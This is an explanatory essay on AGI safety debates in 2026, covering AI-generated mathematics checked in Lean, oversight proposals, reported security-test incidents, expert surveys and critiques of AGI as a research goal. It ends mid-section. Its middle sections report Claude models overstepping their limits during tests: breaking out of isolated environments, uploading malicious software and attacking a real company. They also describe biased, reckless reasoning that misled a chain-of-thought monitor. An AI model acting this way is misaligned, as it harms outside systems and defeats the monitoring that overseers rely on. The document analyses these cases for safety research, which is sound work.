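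On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician reading one manuscript a day would need about two years to read them all.

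OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Readers had had only a day to check the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate.

Mathematicians have an unusual advantage here, because a computer can check a proof. In the programming language Lean, the author writes out every step as code, and the software rejects any step that does not follow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with any.

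Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but a person still has to check that it proves the intended statement. The post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0. An expert would notice this quickly, but longer statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

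OpenAI's release had a similar gap. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the post's author saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

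The first premise is too strong, because people can verify work they could not have produced if they have a reliable checker and can say exactly what they asked for. Most work lacks at least one of these. For example, no program can confirm that a safety report left nothing important out. Even in mathematics, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly run rush to put everything into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

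For work that can't be checked mechanically, Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model could each look for flaws in the other's answer and explain them to a human judge. The aim is a verdict as good as the judge would reach if she understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to think. This could work if flaws are easier to understand than to find, but it also requires the models to report the flaws they find.

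### Long tasks and strategic action

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

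In Anthropic's four cases, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's released products, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

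Anthropic first explained that the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. The models had written this in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and described two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

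Researchers got much of the evidence by editing what Mythos 5 saw and rerunning it from particular points in its record. When they added clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise the outputs as coming from real systems.

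Under DeepMind's scheme, a model that honestly misunderstands where it is has made a mistake, while one that would carry on regardless is misaligned. Better testing may be enough to prevent a repeat of the mistake. Shah and colleagues count a learned bias as misalignment, so Anthropic's revised account puts the case in the category where they expect ordinary engineering to be insufficient. An engineer may need to guard against both mistakes and misalignment before anyone knows which occurred. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents.

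The incidents support only part of the second premise. The models worked for many hours without human help and found ways around obstacles. But they were pursuing the task the testers had set, and Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This falls well short of the system Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2010, which would pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers questioning it afterwards told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

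Anthropic was judging its own products, which is a reason for caution. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

The incidents also show a weakness in using AI to check AI. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the fact. These monitors would have caught the other cases they were tried on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

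### Permanent failures and early preparation

For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favour an "observe and mitigate" approach, in which a company releases a product in stages, watches for harm and then introduces precise remedies. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a change that brought economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Anthropic's response to the incidents followed this pattern. It hardened its test environments, improved its monitoring and added tests for the behaviour it had missed. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

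People cannot learn this way from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to a worry during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had to rule that out by calculation, because a test could have caused the disaster. The third premise is clearly true of failures like this, but it is less clear that an AGI would fail so badly without smaller failures first.

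Smaller failures came first in 2026, but they did not help much. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. In a simulated business, for example, one model called price fixing unethical, then made excuses for doing it. Even so, the company's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated.

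The fourth premise also depends on how long preparation takes. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to establish, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers expected systems with its abilities to be decades away. He argues that people should want very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high.

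But early preparation has drawbacks too. Safety measures designed before the evidence comes in may turn out unworkable, excessive or unnecessary, which Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". As a compromise, they work now on dangers that could arise from foreseeable improvements, and defer more speculative ones, such as those specific to superintelligence. They also prefer measures that developers can quickly add to their existing methods. Such measures are useful if AGI comes soon and waste less effort if it comes late.

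### DeepMind's assumptions in 2026

The compromise works only if researchers can see dangers coming. The plan therefore relies on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | What it means for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using current methods, based on learning from large amounts of data and computing power | Design safety measures for this kind of system |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | Use AI to help supervise AI |
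| Nobody knows when powerful AI will come, but it could be by 2030 | Favour measures that are ready at short notice |
| AI may speed up its own development | Use AI to speed up safety research too |
| Abilities will grow without large jumps, relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go in | Test safety methods on each generation of models |

The first assumption has held so far. The models in Anthropic's incidents learned through large-scale training, reasoned in text and used software tools, all methods that Shah and colleagues had in mind. The mathematics results support the second assumption, since the model proved theorems that people had failed to prove. The third concerns uncertainty, so it is hard to refute, but early dates look more plausible than they did in April 2025. OpenAI's president already thinks his company has reached AGI, though uneven scores make it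 doubtful that Astra meets the Level 4 standard.

On acceleration, Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows.

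For example, let β = 1 and suppose that software efficiency takes a year to double the first time. If r = 0.83, each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the one before. If r = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite in under eight years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow the growth before then.

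The 0.83 estimate is for computer chess and has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. In several other areas of software, the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model also omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which biases its growth estimate upward, and the continued building of more computers, which biases it downward. OpenAI's manuscripts show that AI can do original research, but they are only indirect evidence of a feedback loop, because a theorem in algebra does not usually help anyone build a better model.

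The record is mixed on continuity, the assumption that dangers grow out of earlier and milder versions. Anthropic judged the 2026 incidents more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment, which fits the assumption. However, continuity was also supposed to help developers find problems in time, and it did not do so in these incidents.

The paper's decision to set aside "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns on the job, also needs another look. Shah and colleagues deferred it partly because AI was poor at learning new skills after training. They cited François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of this ability and said that researchers should keep watching for progress. Astra's near-perfect score on the benchmark's third version, at least with the provider adapter, removes part of their reason for waiting, although solving unfamiliar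 games is not the same as changing one's aims.

### Do the premises need AGI?

None of the 2026 evidence required anyone to decide whether a system was AGI. How hard it is to check a system's work depends on the gap between its ability and the checker's in the subject at hand. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, whose moves human experts struggled to judge even though it could only play Go. Strategic action depends on how long a system works alone and what it can access. A narrow system that designs viruses could also cause permanent harm.

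This makes the arrival of AGI a poor time to start safety work, because people who wait for it will start late. Breadth still matters, though, because a narrow system's limits help contain it. AlphaGo could only play Go, while a system with many skills can try another route when one is blocked, as Mythos 5 did. Breadth also makes it harder to find a human expert who can check what the system does outside its main task. A highly capable general system would combine the premises, because it could make hard-to-check plans, carry them out over weeks and do so in many places at once.

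### What AI experts think

Field (2025) asked AI experts about several of these premises in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

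The table shows the share who agreed with each statement and the average answer in each group, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
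| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Field finds two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control and give more weight to safety research. The disagreement is therefore largely about the second premise.

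Only 21% of respondents said they knew a fair amount or more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles, three of which warned about technology, and found no clear change in their views. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since each respondent read just one short article.

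The 77% figure also needs care. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The statement is also easy to accept, because agreeing with it does not require a view on how likely a catastrophe is or how much work it deserves. It also does not mention AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI was too far away to worry about.

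## Why do some people want AGI kept off the agenda?

Some of the experts in Field's survey set AGI aside because they thought it was too far away. Other critics raise objections that would apply even if AGI were close. They argue that the idea is too vague to organise research, that nobody can test a system meant to do everything, that AI's effects will not coincide with any such milestone, or that the term mainly helps the people selling AGI. These objections often appear together, but each needs its own answer. None of them settles whether anybody should build AGI.

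### A poor goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues describe six "traps" for people choosing research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though researchers can fall into all six without mentioning it.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | Journalists repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition the speaker has in mind |
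| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a political or ethical choice as a technical one | A formula for universal intelligence skips the question of which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | A goal wins through luck or money instead of merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because the scores bring prestige |
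| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | A paper praises "generality" without saying whether it means more tasks, new kinds of data or something else |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and experts in other subjects have no say | A company says its system can replace specialists, and nobody asks the specialists |

The complaint about bad science depends on a distinction between exploring and confirming. Suppose a laboratory tries a new model on thirty tests and finds that it does surprisingly well on five. This is useful exploration that suggests what to test next. But if the laboratory presents the five results as evidence that the model is closer to AGI, it is claiming to have confirmed a prediction it never made. A vague goal makes this easy, because almost any improvement can count as progress towards it.

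The "goal lottery" has happened before. For decades most AI researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's models, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. Researchers returned to them partly because chips that do many calculations at once happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that a field united behind AGI could again neglect something valuable. They even doubt the benefits of François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which were meant to encourage new approaches but also gave companies another score to compete on.

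They recommend specific goals, a variety of goals and methods, and a bigger role for outsiders in choosing them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people could easily agree on the words while wanting different things. They would settle its meaning through democratic debate, which would make it more legitimate but no more precise. They also say that disagreement over the meaning of privacy is healthy because it lets the concept adapt, so vagueness alone cannot rule out AGI as a goal.

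Their better argument is that "intelligence" and "generality" invite hype. Both sound useful for almost everything, so the words may keep misleading people however carefully a researcher defines them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that better definitions, such as the levels Morris and colleagues propose, might avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals.

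Most of this argument concerns what AI researchers should try to build. Safety researchers can study AGI without making it their goal, just as a city can plan for a flood without wanting one. But they can still fall for the illusion of consensus if they don't say which system they mean. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly avoided this by specifying a level of performance and listing the harms they wanted to prevent.

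### Testing a system that has no stated purpose

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test AGI the way engineers test other products, because a system meant for every task has no normal operating conditions. A sensor, by contrast, may have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with limited error, within a certain temperature range. A tester can recreate those conditions and see whether it works.

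Some people want AGI kept off the agenda because they think its pursuit has already made existing products less safe. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres object to systems presented as able to do any task, since nobody can design tests that show what people should and should not use them for. Developers are also less likely to document or understand the training data because there is so much of it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead.

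The rest of their paper is about where the goal came from. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, mainly through transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings with technology. They say discriminatory attitudes survive in these movements, although they accept that many people working on AGI do not share the ideologies. This history may help explain why some wealthy donors care so much about intelligence. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on this history, and the history can't show whether AGI would be dangerous.

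The obvious reply to the testing argument is that people already use general-purpose systems and somebody has to assess them. A hospital can test whether a chatbot summarises patients' notes accurately, and a laboratory can test whether the same chatbot helps people make a virus. Each test can inform a decision, though neither shows that the chatbot is safe for everything. Companies also write long specifications of how a model should behave when, for example, a user asks for medical advice or help with a weapon.

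It is less clear whether this approach could work for AGI. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post by a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, describes a hypothetical AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written Bezos instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI like this would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought to specify.

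The post therefore accepts much of what Gebru and Torres say about testing but draws the opposite conclusion about research. Such a system would have to behave well the first time it had a chance to seize power, and researchers could not test this beforehand, so careful engineering would matter more than usual. Perhaps researchers could specify the system's motives instead of its actions, though the post says nobody knows how.

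One reader suggested a more modest aim, such as 99.99% reliability in a single response on a narrow task. That would be an improvement, but a million responses would still include about 100 failures. An agent taking 10,000 steps, each with an independent 0.01% chance of failure, would have only a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. The post's author also pointed out that a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Mythos 5 had this weakness.

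If nobody can test a system safely, that is a reason to be cautious about building it, and governments would need to know. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio say in *Science* that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that people cannot safely test. For example, a regulator could refuse permission when a developer cannot show that a system is safe. This would give Gebru and Torres much of what they want, but only if AGI, or systems like it, stayed on the agenda.

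### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think people expect too much from the moment AGI arrives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

Their reasoning starts with the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and businesses adopt them, and then organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly speeds up the early ones. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

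In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They say AGI would have neither feature, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

They also explain why a better definition would not help. Whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends partly on what society lets it do. For example, an AI that is not allowed to run large medical experiments on people cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher. A definition based on understanding or reasoning is hard to apply because these are hard to observe inside a machine. Benchmark results are easy to observe but are a poor guide to usefulness. On this view, people could recognise AGI only after seeing what it had done to the world.

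Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people give it. Power is how much it can change its surroundings, which depends on whether people let it spend money, give orders or use the internet. They think people can keep AI's power limited even as its capability grows, because businesses have strong reasons to supervise their systems and regulators can give them more. They therefore reject the idea of a point beyond which humanity can no longer stay in control.

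They made one important exception, for AI that could improve itself without limit. Its effects might arrive suddenly, so they wanted early warning systems for it. But definitions of AGI don't measure this ability, so a system could be AGI without being close to unlimited self-improvement, or be close to it without being AGI.

That exception has since become more prominent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI and that, in any case, a better design could not remove obstacles outside the system. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. In November he and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, whose first research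 question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They have changed their emphasis more than their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

The declarations in September 2026 that AGI had arrived had little visible effect, which supports the claim about announcements. But the declarations might have mattered under the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft dropped in April, so people can make AGI a milestone just by writing it into an agreement.

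Evidence about self-improvement is more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has improved quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics results partly fit this pattern, because a computer can check a proof. But the rejected papers predate Astra's release, and one round of reviews can't show how long the gap will last.

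Test results are only indirect evidence about whether AI will spread slowly, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow effects even if capabilities grew quickly. They also told readers not to change their minds over a single disappointing or impressive model. Data on how people use AI, and on how much more they produce with it, would be better evidence. Narayanan has noted that software engineers and AI researchers are having to adapt before most other professions. This fits the view that AI spreads at different speeds in different jobs, but it is not entirely reassuring, since their work could speed up AI development.

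The security incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with their framework. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. But Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, using access that nobody had meant to give them. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented this, which supports the idea that limits outside a system can contain it. However, the guide's claim that control did not "even seem particularly hard" appears to understate how hard it is to set up those limits correctly.

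Critics also question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by a blogger called oliviahelens, argues that the essay making this comparison is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that they need to acknowledge how different AI may be. The essay's popularity is not evidence for or against it. But even a change that takes forty years could leave people sharing the world with machines unlike anything they have dealt with before.

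People can doubt that AGI is an important milestone and still think AI is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, doubts that AGI will be the key moment because AI's abilities are so uneven, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He thinks this makes evaluation more urgent, because an AI system may already have dangerous abilities while it is still weak at other things. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that the argument about diffusion does not apply to laws about the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

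### Who benefits from the word?

Hanna and Bender say in Tech Policy Press that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people trying to build it or the followers of fringe ideologies. They think the promise of AGI makes a chatbot look like the first step towards a machine that can solve almost anything, and that politicians and executives then offer that promise in place of difficult policies. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

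They also connect the word to public decisions. Promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge programme of data centres announced at the White House in January 2025. They also helped to motivate a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate later removed. The term can be useful in a sales pitch or a lobbying campaign, but it's hard to tell from these cases how much it mattered, since companies would probably have wanted data centres and lighter regulation anyway.

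*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promise of AGI lasts because nobody can check it yet. Ordinary hype fades once a product arrives and people see whether it works. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so investors can keep believing in it. Vagueness also helps the promise last, because a company that promises general intelligence can change what the term means and carry on, whereas everyone can see when a company promises a better insulin and fails.

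Some of the evidence fits the theory of deep hype, in which promoters make a new promise before anyone can check the old one. At the Stargate announcement, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming very soon but added that it was not the goal, because superintelligence would come next. But the theory is hard to test, because people who reach one target often set another, so a technology that really was improving might produce the same behaviour. Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on statements by prominent supporters of AGI, which can show what they promised but not whether they were wrong.

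In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe a similar habit among writers who make predictions about AGI. They say these writers treat AGI less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and Shalizi think such predictions leave out the institutions that any technology has to work through.

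A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, and many people who warn about powerful AI have nothing to sell. Norbert Wiener was worried in 1949, long before anyone could invest in AGI. Banning the word "AGI" would also do little to stop people from using such claims to sell AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic already avoids the term and writes about "powerful AI", and the 2023 statement on extinction used neither term. Hanna and Bender advise asking what a speaker gains from AGI, which helps people judge the speaker's reliability, but they still have to examine what the system can do.

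AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, and they object only to AGI getting so much attention that it crowds out the governance of existing systems. Whether it does so is a separate, empirical question. They prefer to start with human rights, democratic control and evidence about how AI affects particular communities.

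Müller and Spielkamp mainly object to calculations in which enormous stakes let even a tiny chance of disaster outweigh any present injustice. They argue that such probabilities are personal guesses, because nobody can observe AGI arriving repeatedly, as they can observe repeated coin flips. They add that violating someone's basic rights is not simply a smaller harm that a larger benefit can cancel.

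The criticism is strongest against calculations with enormous stakes and invented probabilities. But every forecast about something new involves judgement, including Müller and Spielkamp's own. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with existential threats. If each of those three steps had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 0.8% chance. Nobody has good evidence for the 20% figure, but without some estimate it is hard to say whether this danger deserves more attention than misalignment. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that the argument needs more research.

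### Should anyone build it?

Another reason for keeping AGI out of AI safety is that including it may settle by default the question of whether to build it. If governments treat AGI as one more safety problem, they may discuss only how to build it, much as safety engineers usually work on making a planned bridge safer rather than deciding whether the town needs it.

In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres complain that researchers are trying to create "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. Müller and Spielkamp similarly object that people start by assuming AGI may exist and end by treating its arrival as certain. All other policies then have to fit around it, although governments could choose to promote or avoid AGI itself.

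Safety work might also help companies justify what they are doing. Jaiswal explains that Gebru and Torres think companies can present themselves as AI safety organisations protecting humanity while they make unsafe products and gather power. Having a safety team can suggest that the remaining dangers are technical problems which experts have under control. Shah and colleagues' plan for AGI shows how natural this assumption is. They ask how a developer can prevent severe harm as AI improves, which is a sensible question for a company's engineers, but a public debate could start with whether to build AGI at all.

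In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had signed the milder statement of 2023, did not sign this one.

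The statement does not cover AGI as such, so it would allow a system that merely matched people. *Keep the Future Human* would keep the "gate" closed to superintelligence and also to "full" AGI, meaning a highly capable system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could still build narrow systems, general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, and general systems at human but not superhuman level.

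Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions of this kind. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and that policies based on the difficulty of controlling it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Under a prohibition, people would lose some useful systems, and inspectors would need access to companies' secrets, which governments could abuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. That strengthens the case for some insurance against their being wrong, though not necessarily for a prohibition.

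Safety research would be necessary under any of these policies. Companies need to know how to control AGI or superintelligence if they build it. If governments prohibit it, they need to define what they have prohibited, measure how close a system is to the prohibited threshold, detect violations, and plan for the possibility that a country or company builds it anyway. Under the October statement, the prohibition would end only after scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe, and they could hardly reach that view without studying the problem.

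People can study AGI without being committed to building it. Bengio, for example, works on AI safety and also signed the call for a prohibition. But his example doesn't fully answer the worry that safety research helps justify building AGI, because some kinds of safety research serve a developer better than others. A method that makes a model more obedient also makes it a better product, while proof that nobody can reliably control a certain kind of system would give a company a reason to stop, so companies have less incentive to look for such proof. Governments and charities could correct some of this bias by paying independent researchers to investigate whether control is possible, including researchers who expect that it isn't.

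## Does concern about long-term risk draw attention from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch's complaint that AGI crowds out the governance of existing systems is one version of a broader causal claim, the distraction claim. It holds that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this claim and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

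The distraction claim combines four claims that need different evidence. Because of concern about existential risk:

- the public worries less about present harms
- politicians do less about them
- donors and governments spend less on them
- fewer researchers work on them

Answering this question requires comparing the world with one in which fewer people worried about existential risk. A large grant for research on extinction risk doesn't show that work on AI's present harms lost money, because the donor might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets.

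Calling a shift in attention a "distraction" also implies that the shift was a mistake. Evidence can show whether attention moved, but not whether the shift was a mistake. If a donor moves money from work on biased lending to work on preventing human extinction, people who think extinction is a serious danger will consider that sensible.

### Is attention a fixed quantity?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives one of the few accounts of how concern about long-term risk would draw attention from present harms. Richards and two other academics in Montreal wrote it with Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk at once, and money goes to whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to gather on a few subjects. If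 extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, something else must receive less. They add that rules written for a future superintelligence may not suit present problems. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly could make it harder to keep the industry transparent or prevent monopolies.

They object to ranking existential risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which is a narrower objection than the distraction claim often implies. They support some research on existential risk and accept that talk of rogue AI draws the attention of politicians and the public to AI safety.

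The rival idea is that worry about one harm from AI makes people more alert to others. Both ideas are compatible with finite attention, because attention to AI can grow at the expense of other subjects. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Alarm about extinction then raises the total to 30 hours, which members divide equally between the two concerns. Present harms now get 15 hours instead of 10, but their share has fallen from 100% to 50%. Whether they have gained or lost attention depends on which of these figures is used. If the total had stayed at 10 hours, present harms would have got only 5. The extra 20 hours might come from pensions or climate change, and Richards and colleagues worry about that kind of loss too.

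*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. According to this reconstruction, the distraction occurs because such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet.

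For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the investment then alarmed people. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported but allow that there may be some trade-offs. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion.

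### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. It reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across subjects.

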